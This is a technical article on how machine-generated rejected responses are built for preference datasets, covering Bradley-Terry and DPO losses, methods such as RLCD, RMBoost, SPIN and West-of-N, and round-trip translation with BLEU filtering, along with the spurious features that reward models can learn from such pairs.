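# Synthetic rejected responses in preference data: how they are made, where they fail, and what the scorer learns from them

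## What a rejected response teaches a reward model

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Developers train language models on many such pairs to teach them which answers people prefer. The chosen response may come from a person or a capable model. The rejected response is often synthetic, which means that a machine generated it, either to be deliberately worse or by a method that the dataset's makers assumed would make it worse. One simple method is to use software to translate a good answer into another language and back, then label the result rejected.

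The classic use of preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its responses score higher. The reward model is usually a language model too, with an extra layer on top that turns its internal state into the score.

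Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Generative Reward Models*. The prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One response is "Dolphin and shark." The other is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." A model they had trained to compare answers picked the first, because the prompt asked for two species and the second response names three.

An LLM judge reads the prompt and both responses and names the better one, with or without fine-tuning for the task. Mahan and colleagues tested an untuned judge, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a large open preference dataset. When it reasoned before answering, it agreed with the dataset's labels on 67.75% of pairs, compared with 73 to 74% for a reward model trained on UltraFeedback. Judges fine-tuned on the same training data could match the reward model on the held-out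 pairs and did better on unfamiliar tasks. A scorer is any learned system that ranks responses, including reward models and LLM judges.

### Why machines write the rejected side

Human preference labels cost much more than AI labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that one human label on a pair of Reddit summaries cost $0.67, excluding annotator training, and one GPT-4 label cost $0.06. Lambert's more recent figures are about $1 or more for a human preference, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and less than a cent for AI feedback, a gap of at least a hundredfold. The two estimates cover different tasks, so the trend between them is rough.

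There is also little preference data to buy or download in languages other than English. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) examined five open preference datasets and found that most were 96 to 99% English. The exception was TuluDPO, with about 12% of its samples in other languages, mainly French and German. Collections of human votes cover more languages but are concentrated in a few. *mR3* (2025) describes a collection of about 140,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. It spans 126 languages, but English, Polish, Russian and Chinese make up 74% of it, and the other 122 average about 300 comparisons each. HelpSteer3-Preference has about 40,000 pairs in 13 languages, all labelled by humans.

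Even good single answers are scarce. In *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) looked for openly available instruction data written by native speakers rather than translated. They found no such dataset for French and only a few for Chinese. They therefore worked in Chinese, kept the original responses as the chosen side, and had a language model produce the rejected side from them. This method turns a dataset of good answers into preference pairs without requiring anyone to compare responses.

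### The Bradley-Terry loss

Reward models mostly learn through a formula that Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952. It turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training lowers the following loss, averaged over all pairs, with the natural logarithm:

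loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response, "Dolphin and shark", a score of 3 and the rejected response a score of 1. The formula converts this gap of 2 into a probability of 0.881 that people prefer the chosen response, so the loss is −log 0.881, or 0.127. The gradient weight is one minus the probability, or 0.119. Training pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with that strength.

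| Score gap (chosen − rejected) | Probability | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

A pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin teaches it almost nothing more. A mislabelled pair can have a much larger effect, because the loss treats the wrong label as the model's mistake. If the model rates the truly better response 2 points higher but the label favors the other, the gradient on the score difference is more than seven times as large as it would be with the correct label.

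The label also doesn't record how much worse the rejected response is. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers often reduce people's rankings to a chosen and a rejected response and discard the size of the difference. A response with a slightly clumsy sentence can therefore get the same label as one with a dangerous falsehood.

### DPO and its implicit reward

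*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The method, DPO, starts from the usual RLHF objective, which is to maximize reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. A constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

Mathematicians already knew the ideal solution to that objective. The best model π takes the probability that the reference model π_ref assigns to each response y, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

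r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

where x is the prompt and Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so both responses in a pair share it, and the subtraction inside the Bradley-Terry formula removes it. Writing y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, what remains is the DPO loss:

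loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − β log( π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ) )

Each β-log term is an implicit reward. It measures how much more likely the trained model is to produce a response than the starting model was, and it serves as the reward model's score. A language model trained with DPO can therefore also score responses.

If β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 15, the gap in implicit reward is 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the loss is again 0.127. The gap and the loss are the same if the chosen response's log-probability has fallen by 5 and the rejected one's by 25. DPO can thus reduce the loss on a pair while making both responses less likely.

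### Only the difference counts

Both losses depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A pair therefore carries no information about whether either response is good in absolute terms. Anything that adds equally to both scores, such as a shared topic or set of facts, cancels out.

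The scorer can learn from any difference between the two responses. The rejected ocean answer names too many animals, but it is also longer, eight words against three, and is a full sentence while the chosen one is not. A single pair does not show which of these differences earned the label. A large and varied dataset can, if the irrelevant features appear sometimes in the chosen response and sometimes in the rejected one. But when one machine process wrote every rejected response, the traits it leaves in its text are always on the rejected side, and the scorer can lower its loss by treating them as signs of poor quality. The same can happen with any feature that differs systematically between chosen and rejected responses. Djuhera and colleagues found an unusually clear example in Code-Preference-Pairs, a dataset of programming answers. Often the only difference between the two responses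 in a pair is whether the code has inline comments, so the pair can teach the scorer a preference about comments but very little about code.

Sometimes the systematic difference between chosen and rejected responses is what the developer wants to teach. Guo and colleagues wanted Chinese that sounds native, so a rejected response that says roughly the same thing as the chosen one in unnatural wording suits their purpose well. The same pair is a poor choice for training a reward model to recognise correct answers, because both responses make much the same claims and so differ little in correctness.

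The label also depends on the prompt. If the user had asked for some common ocean animals, the three-animal sentence would have been a good answer. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) warns that a model shares its parameters across prompts, so if a coherent type of response appears only as rejected, the model may rank it lower even on prompts where it would be useful. The paper proposes adding a reverse pair, which uses a prompt that the rejected response does satisfy and swaps the two labels.

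### Judged labels and assumed labels

Developers can label a preference pair by judging two existing responses, or they can choose the label first and then make a response to fit it, usually by making a good one worse. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes a judged dataset, in which an LLM scored responses from several models. The developers kept a pair only if the chosen response scored at least 8 and beat the rejected one by at least 2 points. They took the rejected responses from their own models and ended with 98,273 pairs. Round-trip translation normally sets the label first, and the translated text is marked as rejected because it is a translation.

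*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analyses the errors each route introduces. Judging adds label noise. If people would favour response B in only 5 of 100 pairs, and a judge flips one label in five, the judge's data will show B winning in 23 of 100 pairs (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2), which is 4.6 times as often as it should.

Real datasets contain doubtful labels. Djuhera and colleagues scored their five collections with an independent reward model, and in four of them the chosen response got the higher score in only 70 to 80% of pairs. The reward model also makes mistakes, so the remaining pairs are not necessarily mislabeled, and the team suspects that some of the disagreement comes from pairs whose two responses are nearly identical.

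Assuming the label avoids the judge's noise but introduces a distribution shift, because the manufactured response may be text that a model would rarely write when simply answering the prompt. Shen and colleagues measure this shift as the probability of the response under the manufacturing process divided by its probability under ordinary answering. The closer this ratio is to one, the less the synthetic data distort training. Their method prompts a language model to damage or improve an answer on named points, such as accuracy or coverage. Across three datasets and four kinds of reward model, it beat the other ways of making synthetic pairs that they tested.

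That result supports deliberate worsening, but the analysis assumes that the worsening worked and the label is therefore true. Unlike an instruction to remove key facts from a summary, a round-trip translation through English doesn't specify a defect in advance. If the translation comes back as good as the original, the procedure still labels it as worse and doesn't catch the error unless someone adds a check.

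The ratio is also why researchers care whether a response is on-policy, meaning that it was sampled from the model being trained. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO with both responses drawn from the reference model, which is the same model at the start of training. When they use public datasets with responses from other sources, they first tune the reference model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch. Translated responses are harder to classify. In one of Guo and colleagues' set-ups, the model being trained produced its own rejected responses by following instructions to translate, so it might never have written them in reply to the original prompt.

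### Round trips, back-translation and translationese

*A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter, 2021) defines round-trip translation as translating a text into another language, called the pivot, and then back into the original. One-way translation stops after the first step, as when a developer translates an English preference dataset into Hindi and trains on the Hindi. The distinction matters because a reward model's loss depends on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. One-way translation machine-translates both responses, while a round trip on the rejected response alone leaves the chosen one unchanged.

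Many papers call the round trip "back-translation", which can be confusing because the term usually means something else in machine translation research. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) wanted to improve an English-to-German system and had plenty of German text without English counterparts. They machine-translated the German into English and trained the system on the resulting pairs, with the synthetic English as input and the original German as the target output. This method translates the text only once, and the machine's errors stay in the input. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) uses the term in the same sense. In the preference papers, the text is translated twice, and the machine's output becomes the rejected response.

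Bayer and colleagues also recommend back-translation for enlarging training sets, because it tends to preserve a text's meaning and therefore its label. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) relies on the same property when it back-translates prompts and leaves the responses unchanged. A DPO model preferred the same response before and after the change in 94.11% of the selected examples from a set of Reddit summaries and 97.20% of those from a set of assistant dialogues. These figures are favourable because the selection kept only pairs on which the model was already fairly confident. Even so, it is awkward that some work relies on back-translation to preserve quality while other work relies on it to lower quality.

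The second line of work is meant to add translationese, the features of wording and grammar that distinguish translated text from text first written in the language. Guo and colleagues give the example of "the winner was announced" translated literally into Chinese. The result is grammatical, but Chinese writers rarely use the passive there, and it sounds too formal. Text can have these features without having been translated. The pattern of pronoun, auxiliary and verb, as in "he was named", appeared 175 times in a sample of 40,000 word sequences from native English and 10 times in native Chinese. In Chinese that Llama 3.1 wrote itself, it appeared 56 times.

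Translationese is one source of what may be called a translation trace, any sign that lets a scorer detect that a text was machine-translated. People may not notice translationese. Annotators whom Guo and colleagues asked to rate naturalness reported that they could hardly judge it from individual texts, because each oddity looks acceptable on its own and stands out only by its frequency. A scorer, however, is trained on thousands of pairs in which the same oddities always carry the same label.

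## Ways of generating a worse response

Developers can make a rejected response by having a weaker model answer the prompt, changing the prompt so that the answer misses the point, damaging a good answer, or sampling several answers and rejecting the worst.

The examples below use the prompt "In two sentences, why does the Moon have phases?" and the chosen response "The Sun always lights half of the Moon. As the Moon orbits Earth, we see different amounts of the lit half." The rejected responses are invented, but they follow the procedures of four methods.

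| Method | What the developer does | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | Gives the same prompt to a small model | "The Moon has phases because it goes around the Earth. This happens every month." |
| Opposite prompts | Tells the model to be unhelpful | "Look at the sky on a few different nights. You'll work it out." |
| Altered instruction | Has the model explain lunar eclipses instead | "Earth passes between the Sun and the Moon. Its shadow then falls across the Moon." |
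| Worse on a named aspect | Has the model make the chosen answer less accurate | "The Sun always lights half of the Moon. As the Moon orbits Earth, Earth's shadow covers different amounts of the lit half." |

Only the last answer contains a false statement. A reward model could learn to reject the unhelpful answer from its tone and the eclipse answer from its topic. The last answer shares nearly all its words with the chosen response, so rejecting it takes some knowledge of astronomy.

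### Using a weaker writer

*Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2023) built a preference dataset by assuming that some models answer better than others. Its system, ALMoST, started with 10,000 machine-written prompts. Five versions of LLaMA, Meta's open language model, answered each one. The versions differed in size and in the example conversations placed before the prompt. The version assumed to be best had 30 billion parameters and three carefully written examples, and the one assumed to be worst had 7 billion parameters and a single standard example. In any pair, the answer from the higher-ranked version became the chosen response.

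A bigger model can give better answers on average and still give a worse one on a particular prompt. Kim and colleagues write that their assumptions are "often wrong", and that the errors made reward model training unstable. Parts of the ranking were doubtful even on average. GPT-4 judged each version against Alpaca-7B, another open model, in 160 comparisons. The 7B model won 12 comparisons whether it had one standard example or three, although the ranking put the three-example version higher. The kind of example also mattered more than size. The 7B model won 52 comparisons with the careful examples, while the 30B model won 39 with five standard ones.

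The team therefore added two filters. The first removed responses with phrases such as "I don't know" and kept a pair only if the chosen response was longer than the rejected one or not unusually short. The second kept a pair only if another reward model, trained on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, also scored the chosen response higher. The final reward model matched human preferences on 65.2% of a set of helpfulness comparisons. Leaving out the second filter lowered this to 63.3%, and leaving out the first lowered it to 55.5%, which is worse than always picking the longer answer (59.4%).

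Kim and colleagues' length rule keeps every pair whose chosen response is longer and removes some whose chosen response is shorter, so it raises the share of pairs in which the longer response is chosen. They argue that the rule doesn't teach a preference for long answers, and their reward model did beat the simple length baseline.

Intel's Orca pairs, a widely used open dataset, were built on the assumption that a weaker model gives worse answers. The chosen answers come from OpenAI models and the rejected ones from a Llama 2 model. Argilla, which makes data-labelling tools, later relabelled the dataset with an LLM judge, which scored some pairs as ties and some rejected answers above the chosen ones. Because the models come from different companies, their answers also differ in house style, so a scorer may learn to recognise the model family instead of the better answer. Researchers are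 still interested in weak-model pairs, partly because of the delta learning hypothesis (2025), which holds that the difference between two answers can be useful for training even when both are weak.

The weaker writer can also be the model being trained. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, SPIN. They take a dataset of prompts with good responses, have the current model answer the same prompts, and label its answers as rejected. They then train the model to favour the dataset's responses, using a loss much like DPO's with the previous version of the model as the reference. The improved model writes the next round of rejected responses.

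One prompt in the SPIN paper asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The chosen response opens with a disclaimer about lacking current data and then names buses. The rejected one states that 55% of commuters use cars. The disclaimer makes the chosen response more transparent about its limits, but SPIN labels it as chosen only because it came from the dataset, and doesn't check whether buses or cars are more common.

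SPIN improved its starting model's average score on standard benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, using 50,000 prompts. But its labels become less reliable as the model improves. Chen and colleagues prove that training reaches its optimum when the model's responses have the same distribution as the dataset's. At that point the two responses in a pair are equally good on average, and the label carries no information about quality. If the model surpasses the dataset on some kinds of prompt, SPIN will reject the better response. The dataset was UltraChat, which consists mostly of dialogues that ChatGPT generated, although Chen and colleagues describe its responses as human. The scorer was learning to tell one model's writing from another's.

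### Changing the prompt

A single model can write both sides of a pair if it gets different instructions for each. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein et al., 2023) gave an untuned LLaMA model two copies of the same conversation. Just before the assistant's turn, one copy described the assistant as harmless and the other described it as harmful. The response to the "harmless" copy was labelled as chosen and the other as rejected, without scoring either. In one conversation, a user wants to make an insulting claim about someone. The chosen response calls this a bad idea and mentions the consequences for the person's life, while the rejected one begins "By all means, please do".

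RLCD uses opposite prompts to make the two answers differ more, because two ordinary answers to one prompt are often about equally good and a judge's choice between them is mostly noise. Yang and colleagues also keep the wording of the two prompts as similar as possible, so that the responses differ in little besides harmlessness. They can't fully control this, because asking for a harmful answer may also change the answer's tone or length. For instance, the rejected response about the insult is gleeful as well as harmful, and a scorer could learn to penalise the glee.

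The researchers tested the pairs by training reward models on them and measuring the models' accuracy on 2,000 human-labeled comparisons. They did the same with pairs that a LLaMA model had judged.

| Model that made the data | Labels | Harmlessness accuracy | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | From the prompt | 52.4% | 64.4% |
| LLaMA-7B | From a judge | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| LLaMA-30B | From the prompt | 55.9% | 66.7% |
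| LLaMA-30B | From a judge | 45.7% | 66.2% |

Opposite prompts did better in every row, but their harmlessness scores are close to the 50% that guessing would give. A second experiment kept RLCD's responses but replaced their assumed labels with a judge's. When LLaMA-7B was the judge, GPT-4 preferred the chatbot trained on the assumed labels in 86.0% of harmlessness comparisons. With LLaMA-30B that fell to 54.6%, and for story outlines GPT-4 preferred the chatbot trained on the judge's labels 63.6% of the time. Assumed labels were a good substitute for a poor judge's labels, but today's judges are far better than LLaMA-7B, so the large advantage from 2023 may not carry over.

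The assumption that the "good" prompt produces the better response can also fail on individual pairs. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that models sometimes misunderstand instructions and that sampling is random. Its method also has the same model score the responses using a pair of opposite prompts.

An openly unhelpful answer is also easy to spot, which limits what a scorer can learn from it. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, wanted rejected answers that read well. They had a model answer the user's instruction normally and used that answer as the chosen response. They then asked for a new instruction that was "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the original, along with a high-quality answer to it, which became the rejected response to the original instruction.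 The eclipse answer in the table is an example, since it is correct and clear but answers a different question.

Wang and colleagues used the pairs to train an LLM judge and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a scorer picks the better of two responses. The untrained judge scored 75.4%. After one round of training on the altered-instruction pairs, it scored 83.8%, compared with 80.7% when the rejected answers came from asking the model for bad ones. The gap is modest and comes from a single comparison, but it suggests that a judge learns more from well-written rejected answers.

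The method can fail if the new instruction is so close to the original that its response also answers the original, or if the original prompt is so hard that the supposedly good response is wrong too. The second problem was a real possibility here because the team selected 20,582 reasoning prompts that they expected to be challenging.

They did check the labels, but weakly. The judge compared each pair up to 15 times, and the pair stayed in the dataset if at least one verdict agreed with the label. Suppose the judge independently sides with the label only one time in ten. The chance of at least one agreement is then

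1 − 0.9^15 = 0.79

so about four in five such pairs would survive, and the judge would train on the one verdict that agreed.

After five rounds, the judge reached 88.3% on RewardBench. Its agreement with people on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations with human votes, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. There may have been little room to improve, since GPT-4 scored only 79.1% there. Still, the large gain on RewardBench doesn't establish a similar gain in agreement with people.

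The altered instruction also makes it easy to build the reverse pair that *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* recommends. For the prompt about eclipses, the answer about eclipses is chosen and the answer about phases is rejected.

### Editing a finished answer

A developer can also give the model a good answer and ask for a worse version, as Shen and colleagues do in RMBoost. Their prompt for question answering defines relevance, factuality and completeness, and the model picks a few of these to make worse. The prompt includes the original answer, which should make it easier to write a worse one. In RLCD, the model writes each response from a separate prompt that doesn't include the other response.

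Naming the aspects made the reward model more accurate. When Shen and colleagues replaced the definitions with general words such as "bad response", accuracy fell from 68.0% to 63.7% on question answering and by about two points on each of their other two datasets.

Asking a model for a worse response doesn't always produce one that a judge rates lower. An LLM judge disagreed with the intended order in about 25% of RMBoost's pairs, which Shen and colleagues removed. The same check removed fewer than 5% of the pairs made with RLCD's opposite prompts. They suggest that this is because RLCD changes only one aspect at a time. But their RLCD prompt for question answering lists all three aspects and asks for a response that is bad on at least one. A simpler explanation is that a response written from scratch to be bad is more obviously bad than an edited one.

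Removing a quarter of the pairs made surprisingly little difference. Without the check, accuracy was 0.6 points lower on question answering, 1.2 points lower on general instructions and the same on Reddit summaries. The experiment doesn't show whether this is because the judge was wrong about many of the pairs it removed or because the reward model is robust to a moderate number of bad labels.

RMBoost's advantage over opposite prompts was often small too. One of the four reward models trained only on synthetic pairs, Gemini-Nano-2, did slightly better with RLCD's data on all three datasets. On question answering, both methods also tended to produce chosen responses that were longer than the rejected ones, probably because one way to damage an answer is to leave something out. A scorer trained on such pairs can learn to favour length. RMBoost's length ratios were closer to those in human-labelled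 data.

One variant of RMBoost, like round-trip translation, starts from existing good answers. Shen and colleagues took the chosen response from an instruction dataset and had the model write only the worse one. This beat standard RMBoost on two of the three datasets, raising accuracy on Reddit summaries from 77.3% to 79.3%.

CLAIR, a method from 2024, has a stronger model make a small revision meant to improve an answer from the model in training. The revised answer becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one. Because the revision is minimal, topic and structure stay mostly the same, and the scorer has fewer irrelevant differences to learn. The rejected response is also on-policy, so training lowers the probability of something the model actually writes. But the stronger model's edits appear only in the chosen responses, so the scorer may learn to favour its phrasing.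 And if the original answer was already good, the revision may only reword it, in which case the pair penalises a good response.

### Sampling several answers

In West-of-N (Pace and colleagues, 2024), a model writes N responses to a prompt and an existing reward model scores them all. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. Both are ordinary answers to the prompt, so neither shows signs of having been deliberately made worse.

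Pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored one makes the label more reliable. Suppose that quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance. With only two responses, the reward model puts them in the wrong order 25% of the time. With eight, it puts the top and bottom responses in the wrong order only about 4% of the time. The score gap still overstates the difference in quality, and on average half of it is error, because a response can come last by being bad or by being underrated.

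Real scoring errors aren't independent. If the reward model scores long responses slightly too high, picking the highest- and lowest-scoring of many responses will tend to pair a long one with a short one. The new scorer then learns the old one's bias from data in which the bias looks like a clear preference. When Shen and colleagues trained Gemini-Nano-1 on synthetic pairs alone, West-of-N beat ordinary judged pairs on all three datasets, with 73.1% to 62.9% on general instructions. It came slightly behind RLCD and RMBoost.

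In mathematics, an answer key can replace the reward model. Wang and colleagues sampled several solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They used solutions with the correct final answer as chosen responses and those with a wrong answer as rejected responses. Setlur and colleagues (2024) studied wrong solutions like these, which they called synthetic negatives.

An answer key gives a far more trustworthy label than an assumption about which model is better, but it checks only the final answer. Suppose a problem asks how many eggs a baker uses if she uses 3 boxes of 12 and 5 more. If a solution calculates 3 × 12 = 36 and then 36 + 5 = 42, the whole solution is labelled as rejected, including the correct multiplication. A solution with two errors that cancel out would be labelled as chosen. Answer keys can also be wrong. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*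 (2024) found mistakes in 13 of the 30 reference answers for MT-Bench's reasoning, mathematics and coding questions.

NVIDIA used judged labels at scale to tune its Nemotron-4 chatbot, and more than 98% of the tuning data was synthetic. Several intermediate versions of the model generated responses to each prompt. For some harder pairs, NVIDIA sampled the best version repeatedly. Where the task allowed it, an answer key or a short program determined the label. For example, a program could check whether a response had exactly three paragraphs, as the prompt asked.

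Most prompts have no test for which response is better, so NVIDIA at first used an LLM judge, which compared each pair twice with the order of the responses swapped. NVIDIA kept a pair only if the two verdicts agreed. It later switched to a reward model trained on about 10,000 human-labelled examples. On Chat-Hard, the RewardBench category where the two responses are hardest to tell apart, the reward model was right 87% of the time and the LLM judge 54%.

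That gap reflects this judge more than LLM judges in general, since guessing would give 50%. In the same report, GPT-4 models scored between 70% and 75% on Chat-Hard, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81%. The judge that Wang and colleagues trained reached 84%. A developer who uses an LLM judge to pick the rejected response therefore needs to know how accurate that judge is on close pairs.

NVIDIA also used the reward model to deal with rejected responses that were only slightly worse. Ordinary DPO keeps trying to widen the gap in implicit reward, and the team saw this lead the model to "unlearn" good responses that happened to be on the rejected side. Their alternative, reward-aware preference optimization, trains the implicit reward gap a to match the reward model's gap b. In its main form the loss is

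loss = σ(b) log( σ(b) / σ(a) ) + (1 − σ(b)) log( (1 − σ(b)) / (1 − σ(a)) )

If the reward model scores the chosen response only 0.5 points above the rejected one, the loss reaches zero once the policy's implicit reward margin, a, is also 0.5. The DPO loss at that margin is still 0.474, so DPO would keep lowering the rejected response's probability. Stopping at the reward model's gap keeps the policy from exaggerating the difference between two nearly equal responses, provided that the reward model measures the gap correctly.

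Judged labels are still in use. TeleChat2's developers described one such dataset in 2025, and *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (2025) has a model write the prompts, the responses and the labels. In that paper's comparison of label sources, win rates varied widely. The model trained on its own labels had a win rate of 74.0%, compared with 52.8% for labels from GPT-4o and 41.4% for labels from ArmoRM, a reward model. Labels based on length gave 3.3%, below the 8.8% from random labels. When the evaluation corrected for response length, GPT-4o-mini's labels did slightly better than the model's own, at 71.5% against 70.3%.

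### What else differs between the two responses

| Method | Differences besides quality | Is the label checked? |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model (ALMoST, Orca pairs) | Length, formatting and the style of the model family | ALMoST: yes, by two filters. Orca pairs: only in Argilla's later relabelling |
| Own output against a dataset (SPIN) | Everything that separates the model's style from the dataset's | No |
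| Opposite prompts (RLCD) | Tone, attitude and often length | Not in the original method; a 2024 variant adds the model's own score |
| Altered instruction (Self-Taught Evaluators) | Topic and the details of the request | Weakly; one agreeing verdict in 15 is enough |
| Worse on named aspects (RMBoost) | Length, and marks of editing on the rejected side | Optionally, by an LLM judge |
| Minimal revision (CLAIR) | The stronger model's phrasing on the chosen side | No; the method assumes that the revision helped |
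| Best and worst of N (West-of-N) | Whatever the existing reward model wrongly favours | The reward model sets the label, with no separate check |
| Wrong final answer in mathematics | The solution path, and sometimes its length | Yes, but only the final answer |
| Judged responses (Nemotron-4) | The style of the different models, and the judge's biases | Yes, by an answer key, a program, an LLM judge or a reward model |

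## Round-trip translation step by step

To make rejected responses by round-trip translation, a developer needs only a collection of good responses and a translator:

1. Take a prompt and a response that a person wrote in the target language.
2. Choose a pivot language and a translator.
3. Translate the response into the pivot language.
4. Translate the result back into the target language.
5. Compare the new text with the original, and discard the pair if the two are too different or too similar.
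6. Label the original as chosen and the new text as rejected.

In an invented example, the chosen answer about the Moon's phases comes back from German as "The sun always illuminates one half of the moon. While the moon orbits the Earth, we see different-sized parts of the illuminated half." The facts are still right, but the wording is stiffer.

Call the original y, the pivot text z and the final text y′. If the translator always picks its most probable output, steps 3 and 4 are

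z = the text that maximizes P_out(z | y)

y′ = the text that maximizes P_back(y′ | z)

where P_out and P_back are the probabilities that the translator assigns in each direction. The second line doesn't contain y. On the way back, the translator sees only the pivot text and has to guess anything that the pivot text leaves out.

### What each choice changes

Round-trip translation makes most sense when a person wrote the original. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) translated English text from 14 language models into Japanese and back. For the newest models, this removed many features that psychologists associate with difficult reading, such as rare word pairs and nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"). For Llama 3.1 8B, an older and smaller model, the changes were small or absent. The researchers counted these features but didn't test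 whether people understood the translated versions better. Still, if a developer uses a current model's answers as the chosen responses and their translations as the rejected ones, the rejected responses may be easier to read, and the scorer could learn to favor convoluted prose.

The pivot language affects how much the wording changes. Federmann, Elachqar and Quirk (2019) found in *Multilingual Whispers* that translating through a related language was a fairly robust way to produce paraphrases. Clark and colleagues chose Japanese because pivots unrelated to English tend to produce more varied paraphrases. A distant pivot should therefore make the two responses in a pair easier to tell apart, but it also creates more chances for the translation to change the meaning.

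The pivot language also influences which oddities appear in the rejected text. Guo and colleagues wanted to remove English habits from a model's Chinese, so English was the natural pivot. Translating through Japanese would probably have produced different oddities, and a scorer trained on them might have learned little about English-sounding Chinese.

The translator can be a dedicated system or a general chatbot. Clark and colleagues used NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for about 200 languages. Guo and colleagues prompted the chat models they were studying, and told them to show only the translation because chatbots tend to add remarks. They deliberately wrote these instructions in English, because they had found that English prompts made the models' Chinese less natural. Their appendix swaps the instructions for the two directions, presumably by mistake, so anyone who reuses them should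 swap them back. They also sampled the translations with some randomness, so running the procedure twice would give different rejected responses.

Finally, the developer can translate one sentence at a time or the whole response at once. Clark and colleagues translated each sentence separately so they could match every new sentence with its source. This prevents the translator from merging or reordering sentences, but it hides the surrounding sentences from the translator. Japanese often omits the subject, for instance, so a translator who sees only one sentence may not know whether to write "he", "she" or "they". Translating the whole response provides that context but makes it harder to check that no sentence was dropped.

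### A precedent in BLEURT

Researchers trained scorers on round-tripped text before preference pairs became common. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) introduced a metric that compares a candidate sentence with a reference sentence and predicts how highly a person would rate the candidate. The researchers had only a few thousand human ratings for some tasks, so they first trained the model on about 6.5 million altered versions of 1.8 million Wikipedia passages. They made some versions by translating passages into another language and back, and others by blanking out words and having a language model fill them in. They also deleted random words from about 30% of the results.

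Sellam and colleagues mainly wanted the round trips to preserve meaning, but they also valued the translator's mistakes as realistic examples of errors in generated text. They calculated several signals for each pair instead of assuming that the round-tripped sentence was bad. These included word overlap, similarity of meaning and whether one sentence implied or contradicted the other. Another signal, the "backtranslation flag", recorded whether the altered sentence came from a round trip or from filling in blanks. The model learned to predict all of these signals and then trained on human ratings.

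This preparation raised the larger version's agreement with human rankings of translations from 59.8 to 62.5, where 100 is perfect agreement. The gain came from all the alterations and signals together, and Sellam and colleagues didn't measure how much the round trips contributed. Google Research's *Evaluating Natural Language Generation with BLEURT* emphasizes that existing metrics supplied the signals, so adding more examples took very few resources.

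A preference dataset made with round trips is a much cruder version of BLEURT's training setup, because its only label resembles the backtranslation flag. BLEURT also had other signals that could show when a round trip had done no harm, and its final training on human ratings could correct what the model had learned from the synthetic data.

### How Guo and colleagues built their pairs

Guo and colleagues started with Chinese essays from the Firefly dataset and Chinese answers to general questions from the OpenLabel-Chinese Conversations Dataset. They translated each response into English and back into Chinese, then used the result as the rejected response.

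Their filter used BLEU, a score for the word overlap between two texts. BLEU counts how many of the new text's single words also occur in the original, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. If p₁ to p₄ are the four proportions,

BLEU = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

with an extra penalty if the new text is shorter than the original. Identical texts score 1. Guo and colleagues kept a pair only if its BLEU score was above 0.15 and below 0.9. They also dropped responses shorter than 10 words, many of which were in the style of multiple-choice answers and showed little of a writer's style.

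The lower limit was meant to remove pairs in which translation had changed the meaning. BLEU is a rough tool for this, as the first sentence of the Moon answer shows.

| New version of "The Sun always lights half of the Moon" | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sun always illuminates one half of the moon | 7/9 | 5/8 | 3/7 | 1/6 | 0.43 |
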